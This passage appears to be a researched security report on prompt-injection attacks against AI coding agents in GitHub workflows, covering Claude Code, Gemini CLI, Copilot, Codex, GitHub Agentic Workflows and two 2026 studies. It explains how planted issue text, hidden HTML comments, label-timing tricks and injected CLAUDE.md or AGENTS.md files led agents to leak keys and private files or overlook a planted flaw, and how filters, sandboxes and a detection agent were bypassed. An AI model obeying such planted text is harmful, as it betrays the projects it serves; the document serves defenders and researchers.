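In March, Anthropic released version 1.0.77, which protects secrets when a workflow admits users without write access. Claude Code now removes Anthropic and cloud credentials from the environment of any separate program it starts, such as a shell command. It also removes the values used to request identity statements and GitHub's runtime tokens, which would have made Khan's route through Cline's cache harder. It leaves the job's ordinary GitHub token in place because scripts need it to label issues. Anthropic calls the removal "best-effort" in its security document and still advises minimal permissions.

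RyotaK then pointed out that a command for viewing issues could leak data too. GitHub's command-line tool accepts a web address in place of an issue number, so a hijacked agent could put a secret into an address on the attacker's server and ask to view it. Anthropic put a small wrapper script between Claude and the tool. When Claude asks to view an issue, the script accepts only one argument, which must be a number. Claude may still follow a planted instruction, but an issue number can't direct the request to another server.

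Anthropic made the action ignore issues and comments edited after the workflow starts, to break the chain between workflows. An earlier change in Anthropic's *Claude Code Action* did this for comments and reviews, but not for the issue's own text. The rule also helps a maintainer who reads a stranger's issue, finds it harmless and asks Claude to work on it. Otherwise, the stranger could edit the issue a second later and have Claude read the new text.

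The repairs that RyotaK describes were complete in version 1.0.94. Other researchers found separate vulnerabilities over the same months. Tenable's *Anthropic Claude Code Action Runner Arbitrary Code Execution via Malicious MCP Server* (2026) describes how a configuration file in a pull request could make the action start a program of the attacker's choice as soon as a trusted user called Claude. The first response classed Tenable's report as a configuration issue. Anthropic reopened the report after Tenable objected, eventually rated the flaw medium and fixed it in version 1.0.78.

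RyotaK still advises against admitting users without write access, even to workflows with no obvious way to leak data. By June he had reported around 50 ways to get past Claude Code's permission system and run commands. Anthropic still offers the setting that admits these users, for narrow jobs such as labelling. The number of bypasses supports RyotaK's advice for any workflow that holds something valuable, because relying on the permission system would mean assuming that nobody will find another.

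### The file-reading tool

The March repair did not fully protect the Anthropic key. Claude Code needs the key to call the model, so the main program kept it and only the separate programs it started ran without it. Shell commands run as separate programs, and Anthropic could also confine them in a sandbox. But the tool that Claude uses to read files runs inside the main program, and Microsoft found that it could open the system file listing that program's environment variables, including the key.

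Microsoft's researchers tested this in a laboratory workflow. They admitted users without write access because that setting turns on Anthropic's protections. A planted instruction led Claude to read the file and reveal the key. Neither the model's tendency to withhold credentials nor GitHub's automatic secret scanning prevented the leak.

Depending on the workflow, Claude might then be able to send the key out of the runner through a web request, a comment or a public log. On a public repository, an attacker can read the workflow file to see which of these are available. Microsoft demonstrated the theft of an Anthropic key and warned that other credentials might also be exposed. Unlike RyotaK, it did not demonstrate a repository takeover.

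The researchers first had an AI model attack the action from the outside for an hour, which produced nothing useful. They then gave the model the code for the action and its underlying software kit, directed its search, tested its suggestions, and found the flaw. Anyone can download this code, so outsiders could have done the same.

Microsoft reported the gap on 29 April 2026. Anthropic closed it on 5 May, in Claude Code 2.1.128, by blocking the file-reading tool from reading certain sensitive system files. Judging by Microsoft's description, the tool still lacked the isolation that shell commands get, so the protection depends on Anthropic having listed every sensitive file.

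One of the injection attempts that prompted this work by Microsoft targeted a copy of a large open-source documentation project. Someone disguised the attack as a request for diagnostic telemetry. The triage bot followed the instructions, found the right page and added hidden code to it. If a maintainer had merged the bot's pull request, the code would have stolen login tokens from the site's visitors. Microsoft believes the person was testing attacks on the copy before disclosing or exploiting them.

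### A way around the rule on later text

The rule that excludes later text depends on knowing exactly when the workflow started. In August 2026, Jha, of the security company CodeAnt AI, reported in *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* that a collaborator could change that time. The attack requires GitHub's triage role, which lets a person comment and manage labels but not change code.

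Some projects start Claude by adding a label to an issue. GitHub's event notification did not include the time the label was added, so the action searched the issue's history and used the most recent time that label was added. Suppose a maintainer adds the label at 10:01, and the action starts and approves the run. At 10:02 the collaborator posts a comment, which the rule should exclude. At 10:03 the collaborator removes the label and adds it again. If the action checks the history after that, it uses 10:03 as the trigger time, treats the comment as earlier than the trigger and includes it in the prompt.

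Jha ran the unmodified code of version 1.0.185 against simulated GitHub responses. In each of three runs, the comment entered the prompt when the collaborator had reapplied the label, but not when they hadn't or had used a different label. In another test, on a local repository, a maintainer's task for Claude was to copy an approval value from the discussion into a file. Claude copied the collaborator's value, committed the file and pushed it.

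The comment in that test held only a value, with no instruction to Claude, so a model that resisted every prompt injection would have done the same thing. The action had supplied different text from what the maintainer had approved for the run. However, Jha had designed the task so that a single comment would decide the outcome. An attacker would also need an existing role in the project and good timing, which makes the flaw much less dangerous than one any stranger could use.

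Anthropic confirmed the report on 13 August and scored it 7.5. As of 24 August, Jha knew of no confirmed fix. When Jha changed the test to require that the label event come from the same account that had passed the permission check, the action kept the comment out. He recommends also carrying the identity of the approved event through the whole run, because the same person can add the same label twice.

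## Attacks on Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot and GitHub Agentic Workflows

Between December 2025 and August 2026, security researchers got Google, OpenAI and GitHub agents that compete with Anthropic's to act against the projects the agents worked for. The vendors often fixed only the reported attack route, and then someone found another. GitHub also designed GitHub Agentic Workflows on the assumption that attackers would sometimes hijack the agent. It denies a hijacked agent access to much of what it could otherwise steal or change, but in July 2026 researchers still got an agent running on it to publish the contents of a private repository.

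### PromptPwnd

In December 2025 the security company Aikido described a flaw it had found in workflows built on several vendors' agents, which it named PromptPwnd. Daelman's *PromptPwnd* demonstrates the flaw on a workflow from Google's repository for Gemini CLI, a command-line coding agent. The workflow used a Gemini agent to sort new issues and put each issue's title and body into the agent's prompt.

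Google passed text from untrusted users in variables, the standard precaution against script injection. This did not prevent prompt injection, because the model still read the text.

Unlike Cline's bot, which had a full shell, this agent could run only four commands, for printing text and for viewing, editing and commenting on issues. But the job also held a Gemini API key, a Google Cloud access token and a GitHub token that could write to issues and pull requests. Daelman hid instructions in what looked like an ordinary bug report, and the agent used its permission to edit issues to copy the Gemini key and the GitHub token into the issue's text, which anyone could have read on a public repository. Daelman says the cloud token could have leaked the same way.

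Aikido ran the test on a private copy of the repository with test credentials, so no real Google secret leaked. Google fixed the workflow within four days of the report. Daelman does not mention a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities that many companies' scanners check. Projects with the same mistake in their own workflows therefore had to learn about it another way.

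The other agents needed riskier settings before a stranger could attack them. Claude Code Action was exposed if a project let users without write access start it, a setting that RyotaK later criticised. In Aikido's tests, an attacker who could start such a workflow could almost always get a privileged GitHub token, even when Claude fetched the issue itself instead of receiving it in the prompt. OpenAI's Codex was exposed only if a project both let anyone start the agent and removed the default restriction on its administrator rights. GitHub's AI Inference, a simpler tool for calling a model from a workflow, became risky when a maintainer connected it to GitHub's MCP server.

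Aikido said the flaw affected at least five Fortune 500 companies, which it didn't name, but acknowledged that only some of the workflows were confirmed to be exploitable. Aikido sells a scanner for such flaws, so it has a reason to make the problem sound large, although the Gemini test is specific enough to be credible without the company count.

Daelman calls PromptPwnd the "first confirmed real-world demonstration" of its kind. The vulnerable workflow was real, but the attack was a proof of concept. Cline added its triage bot later the same month, and the malicious issue opened in its repository in January was an actual attack.

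### Comment and Control

In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan, with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, showed that one kind of attack worked on agents from three vendors. Guan called it "Comment and Control", a play on the command-and-control servers that attackers normally use to direct hacked machines. This attack needs no such server because the attacker sends instructions and receives secrets through ordinary GitHub posts. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes the entry points and the vendors' responses. VPNCentral's *GitHub comments can hijack Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and Copilot* adds that the attacker could receive stolen keys and tokens in comments or in a commit.

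| Agent | Where the attacker planted text | Where the secrets could appear | Vendor's response | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review, which checks pull requests for vulnerabilities | Title of a pull request | A reported security finding or the workflow's log | Blocked one command | $100 |
| Gemini CLI Action, which runs Gemini CLI in workflows | Title of an issue and comments on it | A public comment | Added warnings to the model's standing instructions | $1,337 |
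| GitHub Copilot's coding agent, which works on issues that maintainers assign to it | Hidden HTML comment in an issue | A commit | Classed it as a known architectural limitation | $500 |

The Claude and Gemini attacks started automatically when the post appeared. The Copilot attack required a maintainer to assign the issue to the agent, but GitHub does not display HTML comments, so a maintainer could see a reasonable request and unknowingly pass hidden instructions to Copilot.

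Khan's *Copilot or Coconspirator* reported the same problem when Copilot's agent was new. The attacker files a legitimate-looking feature request containing a malicious prompt that the maintainer who assigns the request cannot see. The aim is also different, as the hijacked agent is meant to add a vulnerable workflow to the project, which the attacker can then trigger from their own account. Such an attack could do damage even if the agent held no secrets worth stealing, as long as the agent's changes reached the project.

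Copilot had the most protection of the three agents. All three relied on the model's training and on instructions in the prompt, but GitHub had added three defences around the running agent. One filtered secrets out of its environment, another scanned outgoing data for secrets, and a firewall restricted network connections. Guan got past all three, according to a copy of his post on ThreatCluster. Such layers probably stop cruder attempts, but the agent was still working close to valuable credentials, and each layer had to detect an attempt to take them.

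GitHub told the researchers that their report had "sparked some great internal discussions". It called the problem a known limitation, which was candid but gave Copilot's users no fix to install. SecurityWeek mentions no CVE for any of the three findings.

Anthropic rated its flaw critical but paid $100, a small fraction of what it paid RyotaK for findings it rated high. Guan objected that Anthropic's fix only removed a single command, when an agent for security reviews should have only the tools a review needs. He believed the attack would still work with a different payload, but he had not tried a full bypass after the fix.

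Google's fix did not change the Gemini agent's tools. The new warning may make the model less likely to follow malicious instructions, but if the warning fails, the model can do just as much harm as before. The attack was also the second in under five months in which researchers made a Gemini agent post its own API key in an issue.

Guan argues more broadly that a better filter could not reject planted instructions as malformed input, because these agents exist to read issues and pull requests, and hostile text reaches them through that normal work. He thinks the fault lies in keeping powerful tools and secrets in the same environment as that text. Novee Security's work supports his argument, since it suggests that the vendors' narrow repairs didn't last.

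### Novee's findings at Black Hat

On 5 August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented flaws in Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex at Black Hat, a security conference. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that Meged tested each agent against its vendor's own repository with the default configuration, so the vendors could not blame the flaws on a customer's carelessness.

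Meged was more interested in the harness, the software that manages a model's tools, permissions and memory, than in how to persuade the model. In each product, one part of the harness marked something as safe, and a later part relied on that mark for a more dangerous purpose.

The attack on Claude Code began with an instruction planted in an issue. Claude Code ran 23 checks for injected commands, but they treated part of a command as harmless text that the receiving program interpreted differently. The attacker's code then ran on the runner. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, adds that an attacker could read any file there and steal GitHub and Anthropic credentials.

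Anthropic removed Claude's access to the shell. Meged then extracted secrets with read-only commands, which Claude Code approved automatically. After Anthropic closed that route, Meged found another through Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD* describes this as a leak through an allowed domain. A list of permitted sites can keep an agent from contacting an attacker's server, but it doesn't prevent leaks if the attacker can observe what the agent does on a permitted site. Anthropic released several patches and eventually assigned CVE-2026-54316.

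**Gemini CLI.** Google had removed secrets from the environment of the programs that Gemini CLI started, but those programs could still read the secrets from Gemini CLI's own process. Microsoft found a closely related gap in Claude Code. Anthropic had also removed one copy of the secrets, but the file-reading tool could still open the main program's environment, which held another.

Google's advisory appeared on 24 April, over three months before the conference, and OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) lists its severity as 10.0, the maximum. Corgea's *Gemini CLI* links the advisory to CVE-2026-12537 and describes a further weakness. When Gemini CLI ran unattended, it automatically trusted the folder it was working in and loaded settings and environment variables from it. In a workflow, that folder may contain a stranger's pull request. Automatic trust may be reasonable on a developer's laptop,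 because the developer chose the folder.

Google stopped Gemini CLI from trusting folders automatically in unattended use, even though this could break existing workflows, and tightened its rules on permitted tools. This went further than April's warnings in the prompt because it changed which files could configure the agent. The action runs the latest Gemini CLI by default, so most projects would have received the fix automatically. Projects pinned to an older version had to upgrade manually, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-37208*, which credits Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security alongside Meged.

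An OpenAI workflow for finding duplicate issues ran Codex twice in the same working folder. In the first run, a malicious issue could make the agent write instructions into AGENTS.md, a file that Codex loads as project guidance. The second run, which had more privileges, then loaded the file as trusted. Planting instructions in such a file is called configuration-file injection. The attacker here needed no permission to change the repository, because the agent wrote the file for them in the first run.

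OpenAI protected its repository by splitting the workflow into isolated jobs, and it documented AGENTS.md as untrusted input. Underhill gives no CVE and lists the main risk as lasting control over the agent, whereas the other two cases centred on stolen credentials. Novee warned that other organisations with multi-pass workflows might still be exposed and, according to SC Media, found similar configurations elsewhere.

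Meged advised defenders to find every label such as "safe", "read-only" or "pre-approved" and check whether any later component relies on it more than it should. Meged also advised, "Read the defaults, not the documentation." Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code Action, for example, was wrong about bots.

PointGuard AI reports no confirmed widespread exploitation of the Novee flaws at the time of disclosure. Attackers were already trying the general method, though, and Microsoft observed attempts involving agents from several vendors. But most of the evidence for successful theft in these products still comes from researchers.

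### How GitHub Agentic Workflows contains an agent

GitHub first made Agentic Workflows available in February 2026 and announced general availability on 28 October (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*). A maintainer describes a job, such as sorting issues or updating documentation, in plain English. A compiler turns the description into a standard GitHub workflow that runs Copilot, Claude or Codex.

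GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), published five weeks before Guan's post, makes much the same diagnosis. Everything in an ordinary workflow shares one trust domain by default, so a hijacked agent can read credentials, interfere with MCP servers and contact any site. GitHub's designers therefore assumed that the agent would try to read and change things it shouldn't. David C recommended this attitude toward a confusable deputy, and GitHub applied it to most stages of a run.

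The protections start before an issue arrives. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, the compiler pins the actions a workflow uses to exact commits. In strict mode, the default, it also blocks write permissions for the agent and wildcards in the list of permitted sites.

When an issue arrives, the system checks the role of the person who triggered the workflow and cleans the text. It turns HTML comments into visible text, removes links to sites that the maintainer hasn't approved, and cuts off very long posts. This makes some tricks harder, but it doesn't remove instructions written in plain English.

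Filtering content by author protects better against strangers. In public repositories, the agent's GitHub tools by default return only content from owners, members and collaborators, unless someone has approved a particular item. But a triage bot is meant to read reports from people outside the project, so maintainers who want one have to loosen the filter and rely on the remaining protections.

The agent runs in a container, an isolated environment on the runner, and gets only read access to GitHub. A separate program holds its model key and forwards requests to the model provider, so an attacker who repeated Daelman's trick would find no model key in the container. Another program holds the credentials for MCP servers, and a firewall limits outgoing connections to approved sites.

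Even so, GitHub warns that code inside the container may be able to send requests through the program that holds the model key. An attacker could then use the model at the project's expense without seeing the key. Isolation also makes the agent less useful, because coding agents need compilers and other tools from the runner. As a compromise, GitHub gives the agent read-only access to the runner's files and hides selected folders. It also offers small virtual machines as an option for stronger isolation.

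An agent with read-only access can't label an issue or post a reply. It must submit each proposed change to a system GitHub calls safe outputs, which stores the proposals until the agent finishes. Fixed rules then check whether the maintainer allowed that kind of change and whether the agent has exceeded the maintainer's limit, such as three pull requests per run. Further rules remove secrets and unwanted links.

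A second AI agent then examines the proposals. GitHub's *Threat Detection* says that this job looks for prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code, and runs automatically when a workflow uses safe outputs. The job cannot write to the repository, and if it flags a problem, the run stops before anything changes. If the proposals pass, separate jobs carry them out, each with only the permissions it needs.

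The detection agent normally uses the same AI engine as the agent it checks, with different instructions. It also reads output that an attacker may have influenced, so it could make a similar mistake. GitHub lets maintainers add conventional scanners at this stage. The fixed rules, such as a limit of three pull requests, are more dependable than the detection agent or the scanners because text in an issue cannot change them.

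GitHub records network requests, calls to the model and tool use throughout the run. Investigators can use these logs to help find out what an agent did. In Cline's case, outsiders could only partly reconstruct the agent's actions.

### GitLost

On 6 July 2026, Noma Security published a demonstration in which a public issue led an agent on this platform to reveal private files. Levi's *GitLost* describes a workflow that started when someone assigned an issue. The workflow then read the issue's title and body and posted a comment. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

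Noma's researchers wrote an issue that looked like a follow-up from a sales executive after a customer meeting. After an automated process assigned the issue, the agent fetched the README files from one public and one private repository and posted their contents in a public comment. An outsider would have needed only the ability to open an issue, as long as the organisation's automation assigned it. Levi says other triggers also worked.

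The researchers used their own repositories and ran the workflow with Copilot, according to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026). No outside organisation lost data. *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* (Cross, 2026) found no confirmed use of the method against real targets by September.

#### Which protections failed

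The model's own guardrail failed first. Copilot refused the request in its original form and complied after the researchers had tried several variations.

The checks on the agent's output also failed to stop the comment. Secret scanning would have made little difference, because it looks for credentials and a README is ordinary prose. The threat-detection agent was more likely to detect that private text was about to be made public, but if it ran in Noma's test, it did not block the comment.

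The design's other protections were irrelevant to this attack. The agent did not need write access to the repository, because the workflow was supposed to post comments, and it did not need to get past the firewall, because GitHub itself delivered the stolen text. Keeping passwords out of the container did not help, because the attacker wanted documents that the maintainer had already allowed the agent to read.

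#### The platform and the workflow

Reports disagreed about who was responsible for the flaw. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* follows Noma in treating it as a critical vulnerability in GitHub's product. Expert Insights calls the workflow misconfigured and notes that GitHub's guidance already recommended minimal permissions.

The agent's organisation-wide read access had to be set up deliberately. GitHub's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that an agent cannot read other repositories by default. Someone has to create a personal access token that covers them and configure the workflow to use it. Without that token, the agent could not have exposed the private README, even if it had followed the instructions in the issue.

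Consistent with this reading, Levi argues in SC Media's *'GitLost' prompt injection leaks private repos via GitHub Agentic Workflows* that the danger arises when an agent with access to private repositories acts on text from a public one. An organisation may sensibly let an agent read across repositories, for instance to answer questions about related projects. But if that agent also reads posts from strangers and replies in public, it meets all three conditions of Willison's lethal trifecta.

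Still, the configuration doesn't entirely excuse GitHub. Its compiler is supposed to reject overly permissive workflows, and a rule against this combination would be fairly easy to write. The rule could stop an agent that has read a private repository from posting in a public one for the rest of the run. It would work however the attacker phrased the issue, because it depends on where the data came from and where it is going. GitHub had already said in March, four months before Noma's post, that it would add controls "in the coming months" that took account of whether a repository was public or private.

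The workflow's author made the leak possible, and the platform had no effective check to catch the mistake. The configuration is more to blame, but many users of a product that lets people set up agents in plain English won't recognise a dangerous combination of permissions.

#### GitHub's reply

Noma told GitHub about the problem before publishing and proposed a documentation note warning teams about sharing keys between repositories. The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reported in July that GitHub had not added the note or answered questions from The Register, a technology news site. Forkast later reported that GitHub had updated its documentation but issued no CVE, security advisory or public statement.

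A documentation change is a reasonable response to a configuration error, though it reaches only people who reread the documentation. GitHub could not have fixed the problem for every affected organisation with a software update, because the excessive access came from tokens the organisations had created. An advisory might at least have prompted them to check those tokens.

The protections in GitHub Agentic Workflows still depend on how maintainers configure their workflows. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that they do not cover workflows with direct write permissions or custom jobs that maintainers add. A team that wants an agent to use private repositories can limit that agent to requests from team members, and give strangers' issues to a separate agent that can read only the public repository where the issues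 appear.

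## How many workflows are exposed, and what happens in live tests

The attacks on Claude Code Action, Gemini CLI and Copilot show what can go wrong in particular products, but not how many projects are exposed or how reliably such attacks work. Two studies from 2026 address these questions. Wang and colleagues searched GitHub for workflows open to agentic workflow injection. In *GitInject* (2026), Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues set up real workflows for testing and attacked the agents in them.

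### Prompt-to-agent and prompt-to-script injection

The Codex labelling workflow contains both forms of the flaw that Wang and colleagues describe. It puts a stranger's issue title and body into the agent's prompt. In prompt-to-agent injection, that text causes Codex to misuse one of its tools, for instance by running a command. In prompt-to-script injection, the text influences the model's answer, and an ordinary script then acts on that answer. The workflow is vulnerable to this second form because its second job applies the labels from the answer to the issue.

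Prompt-to-script injection can happen without an agent, through a model that can only return text, if a later step uses that text without checking it.

The harm depends on what the script does. Google's example workflow for sorting issues on a schedule sent a batch of issues to Gemini, which returned issue numbers and labels. The script checked the labels but not whether the numbers belonged to the batch, so a planted instruction could change the labels on an unrelated issue or pull request. Google fixed the example after Wang and colleagues reported it. They found more than 100 workflows based on the example or a close variant. Many of these cannot have been exploitable, because only 31 of the study's confirmed cases used Google's action.

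A template that GitHub offered for summarising new issues was more dangerous because it pasted the model's summary directly into a shell command. This allowed ordinary script injection, except that the attacker had to get the model to write the quotation mark that ends the summary. GitHub fixed the template in late February 2026 by passing the summary in a variable. But projects had copied the old version into their own repositories, which the fix did not update, and 93 of the workflows that the study flagged still used it.

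### How TaintAWI follows a stranger's text

Wang and colleagues wrote TaintAWI to find such workflows in large numbers. The program reads workflow files without running them and uses taint analysis, a standard technique that marks untrusted data as tainted and follows it to see whether it can reach a harmful operation.

TaintAWI first requires data on how the reusable components in a workflow, which GitHub calls actions, handle text. Claude Code Action is one example. The researchers had a language model read the settings and documentation of 1,033 actions found in GitHub's marketplace or through their own searches. For each action, the model recorded which inputs become part of a prompt, which outputs contain a model's answer, and whether the action can restrict who starts it. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these records and agreed with 95.9% of the entries. They also reviewed the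 most widely used actions entirely by hand.

The program then turns each workflow into a graph. The nodes are steps and pieces of data, and the edges show where data can flow and the order in which steps run. In the Codex example, TaintAWI marks the issue's title and body as tainted and follows them into the prompt. Codex can use tools, so TaintAWI reports a prompt-to-agent path.

Ordinary taint analysis would stop at the prompt, because no code copies the issue's text into the model's answer. TaintAWI adds a rule that marks the whole answer as tainted if tainted text enters the prompt. It can then follow the answer from the first job into a variable in the second, and from there into the command that applies the labels. When the researchers turned this rule off, TaintAWI found only 103 of the 496 cases they had confirmed.

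Last, TaintAWI checks whether an outsider could start the workflow. A list of permitted users or a check on the author's role in the project can block a path. The Codex workflow's list was set to accept everyone, so TaintAWI ignores it. TaintAWI also ignores any sentence in the prompt that tells the model to disregard injected instructions, since it is part of the text the attacker is trying to override.

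### What the 496 confirmed cases are

TaintAWI scanned 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories and raised 519 alerts. Wang and colleagues reviewed every alert and confirmed 496. Of these, 343 were new and 153 had already been reported but not fixed. The confirmed cases amount to 3.7% of the workflows and affect 440 repositories, or 4.1% of the total.

"Confirmed" means that the researchers examined a workflow and concluded that an outsider could start it and influence something it had the authority to do. They do not report attacking any of the workflows. The figure therefore doesn't show that a particular model would follow a planted instruction, and the harm in each case could be large or small. In 391 cases the stranger's text could influence a change on GitHub, which might only be a label or a comment. In 307 it could influence a shell command or another tool. (Many cases fall into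 both groups.)

Some of these workflows are probably not in use. The researchers chose to report 187 of the 343 new cases first because their repositories had GitHub stars (users' bookmarks) or a record of a successful workflow run. The other 156 had neither, so nearly half of the new cases may not put anyone at risk.

Maintainers also responded to few of the reports. Of the 187 repositories, 102 had no private channel for reporting a vulnerability, so the researchers could only ask the maintainers to set one up. They formally reported the cases in the other 85 and received 26 responses. Maintainers accepted or fixed 24 cases, including one in a repository belonging to OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on software security.

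The study also misses some exposed workflows. Wang and colleagues ran four other scanners on the same files, sampled 400 of the alerts that only those scanners had raised, and found 13 real cases. The collection covers only workflows that use one of the listed actions, so it leaves out those that start an agent directly from the command line.

TaintAWI has a subtler gap with agents that look up the issue themselves. The researchers advise maintainers to give the agent only the issue's number and let it fetch the text through a restricted command. TaintAWI would then detect no tainted text entering the prompt, but the agent would still read what the stranger wrote. Aikido had already found that this approach did little to protect Claude when an attacker could start the workflow.

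### Large differences between actions

The rate averages 3.7% but varies widely between actions. The table compares the number of workflows that use each action with the number of confirmed cases.

| Action | Workflows using it | Confirmed cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's AI Inference | 795 | 393 | 49.4% |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | 244 | 31 | 12.7% |
| Anthropic's Claude Code Base Action | 227 | 20 | 8.8% |
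| OpenAI's Codex Action | 492 | 14 | 2.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Code Action | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% |

AI Inference accounts for 79% of the confirmed cases, but it is not an agent. It sends a prompt to a model and returns the answer, and all of its cases are prompt-to-script. The other 103 cases are all prompt-to-agent, and 26 of them are also prompt-to-script. These 103 cases make up about 0.8% of the workflows that don't use AI Inference. The 3.7% figure is therefore not the share of AI agents that strangers can hijack.

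The low rate for Claude Code Action is probably due largely to its default check for write access. Claude Code Base Action, a more basic Anthropic component, has no such check, and its rate is about 35 times as high. But Wang and colleagues excluded flaws in the actions themselves, so they would have counted a workflow protected by Anthropic's check as safe even while RyotaK's trick with a registered app could bypass it.

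Only 21 of the 1,033 actions (2%) offered explicit control over who could start them, but those 21 include two of the most popular, Claude Code Action and Codex Action, which together appear in 43% of the workflows. Most action developers leave access control to the people who write workflows, who seldom add it. Before accounting for access checks, TaintAWI found that untrusted text could reach something sensitive in 881 workflows. Checks built into the action blocked the path in 335 of these, and checks added by the workflow's author blocked it in only 56, so a safe default in one popular action can protect more projects than a lot of advice to maintainers.

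The number of workflows has probably grown since. In September 2026 Isbarov and colleagues found about 30,300 workflow files on GitHub that referred to Claude Code Action, 2,200 to Codex Action and 1,600 to the Gemini action. The two teams searched differently, so their totals can't be compared directly.

Multiplying these newer totals by each action's own rate gives about 340 exposed workflows. Using 3.7% for all of them gives about 1,260, but this applies AI Inference's problems to tools that don't share them. Neither estimate is sound, because maintainers and vendors have changed their workflows since the rates were measured.

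### Why GitInject runs real workflows

TaintAWI assumes that a model can be manipulated by anything it reads. Isbarov and colleagues tested this assumption with a framework called GitInject. For each run, GitInject creates a temporary repository, adds a vendor's workflow, and opens a pull request or issue containing the attack. GitHub runs the workflow as it would for any project. GitInject then checks what changed, such as whether a password appeared in a comment, and deletes the repository. The researchers used their own accounts and keys, so no one else's project was at risk.

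Earlier tests of prompt injection mostly simulated the agent's tools, which is quicker and cheaper but usually leaves out parts of a real runner. For example, the standard step for downloading a project's code saves the job's GitHub token in a settings file beside the code, unless a maintainer turns this off. An agent that can read files can find the token there. A real runner may also block an attack by hiding variables from the agent or refusing a network connection.

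GitHub's rules for starting workflows also affect whether an attack works, as one abandoned scenario showed. When the researchers asked a Claude model to suggest attacks, it proposed hiding instructions in the error message of a failing test, which a repair workflow would pass to Claude. When they tried this from the repository owner's account, Claude moved a release label to unreviewed code in all five runs. But the workflow never started from an outsider's fork, because GitHub leaves out information about forks that the workflow relied on. A simulation would have missed this restriction and reported a serious vulnerability, even though outsiders couldn't exploit it.

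Isbarov and colleagues adapted their attacks to three simulators, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, and compared the simulated results with live runs over 69 attack channels. Each channel is a combination of an attack, a model and a task for the agent. In the live runs, the attacks succeeded on 14 channels and failed on 55.

AgentDojo correctly predicted 4 of the 14 successes and gave 8 false alarms. InjecAgent and ToolEmu predicted failure every time, so they missed all 14. They still agreed with the live results in 79.7% of channels, compared with 73.9% for AgentDojo, because most attacks fail. A high agreement rate is therefore weak evidence that a simulator can detect successful attacks.

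These results don't show that simulators miss most prompt injections in general. None of the three simulators was built for GitHub workflows. The researchers also chose the attacks with this gap in mind, and six of the ten depended on files, credentials or settings that exist only on a real runner. AgentDojo missed 71% of the 14 successful channels, but with so small a sample, its true miss rate could plausibly be between 45% and 88%.

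### Results of the eleven scenarios

Isbarov and colleagues tried eleven attack scenarios on five workflows built on agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Not every scenario applied to every workflow, so they tested 23 combinations, each on up to three models with five runs per model.

| Aim of the attack | Combinations tried | Combinations that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Steal a credential | 10 | 5 |
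| Make a reviewer overlook a security flaw | 6 | 5 |
| List the owner's private repositories | 3 | 1 |
| Run up the owner's bill for the model | 4 | 4 |

The total of 15 out of 23 makes many of the agents look weaker than they were, because a combination counts as successful if the attack worked on any model tested, including older and smaller ones. The four successes in the last row also did fairly minor harm. An attacker filled a pull request with as much text as GitHub allows and asked for a long answer, which cost the owner $1.11, or $0.32 if the model refused. A hundred such pull requests would cost at most about $111, and maintainers would probably notice them.

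The list of private repositories came from a test of a sample workflow that Cline publishes for its command-line assistant. Anyone could start the workflow by mentioning Cline in a comment. An issue that looked like a routine diagnostic request led the agent to list the owner's private repositories in a public reply. The test used GPT-4o mini, a small, old model, and similar issues failed against the Claude and Gemini workflows.

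Attacks on a reviewer's judgment are harder to notice than stolen credentials. In one scenario, a pull request added a module to protect a website against forged requests. The module took slightly longer to compare secret tokens when more of a guess was correct, so an attacker could work out a token by timing the responses. Claude pointed out the flaw when it reviewed the code without special guidance. When the pull request also contained a project guidance file that excluded such comparisons from the review, Claude approved of how the module handled tokens and commented only on matters unrelated to security. The attack needed no command or password, and its only trace in the logs was a review that didn't mention the flaw.

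### Why a configuration file outranks an issue

That guidance file is an example of configuration-file injection, which Meged also used against Codex and which was the most effective method in the study. A workflow that reviews a pull request usually downloads the project with the proposed changes applied, so if the pull request adds or alters a file such as CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md, the agent loads the stranger's version.

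The guidance file has more authority than the text of an issue because the agent's software loads it before the review starts and presents it as coming from the people in charge. A pull request's description reaches the model as material for its task, and vendors have trained their models to treat instructions there with caution. Claude Code Action's prompt even includes an instruction to "always read and follow" CLAUDE.md, and by then the model has no way to detect that a stranger wrote the file.

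Isbarov and colleagues sent the same instructions through a file and through the pull request's description to separate the effect of the file from the effect of the wording. They tested two attacks on each of seven models that had followed at least one malicious file. In 10 of the 14 comparisons, the attack worked only through the file. In the other four, it worked both ways.

The contrast is clearest for theft of a Gemini API key. The instructions failed in every run on all three Gemini models when they were in the description, and succeeded in every run when they were in GEMINI.md.

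The exact wording made little difference. The researchers had another model rewrite two of the attacks in ten ways and tried each version once on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every version worked in CLAUDE.md and none worked in the description.

The method also works outside GitHub. The researchers wrote similar Claude workflows for GitLab, a rival code-hosting service, and for Hugging Face. Both attacks succeeded on both platforms in all five runs through CLAUDE.md. On Hugging Face, token theft also worked through the description, perhaps because that agent gives both sources the same authority, though the researchers did not investigate the cause.

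#### Newer models

Seven of the nine models tested followed the malicious files. The exceptions were Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, each its vendor's newest model in the study, which suggests that training can help even when the software presents a stranger's file as trusted. But Google's newest model in the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro, followed both files, although it resisted all four attacks through descriptions and issues that the researchers counted for each Gemini model. The researchers reasonably don't call this a trend, because they tested only two file attacks per model. The vendors have since released newer models.

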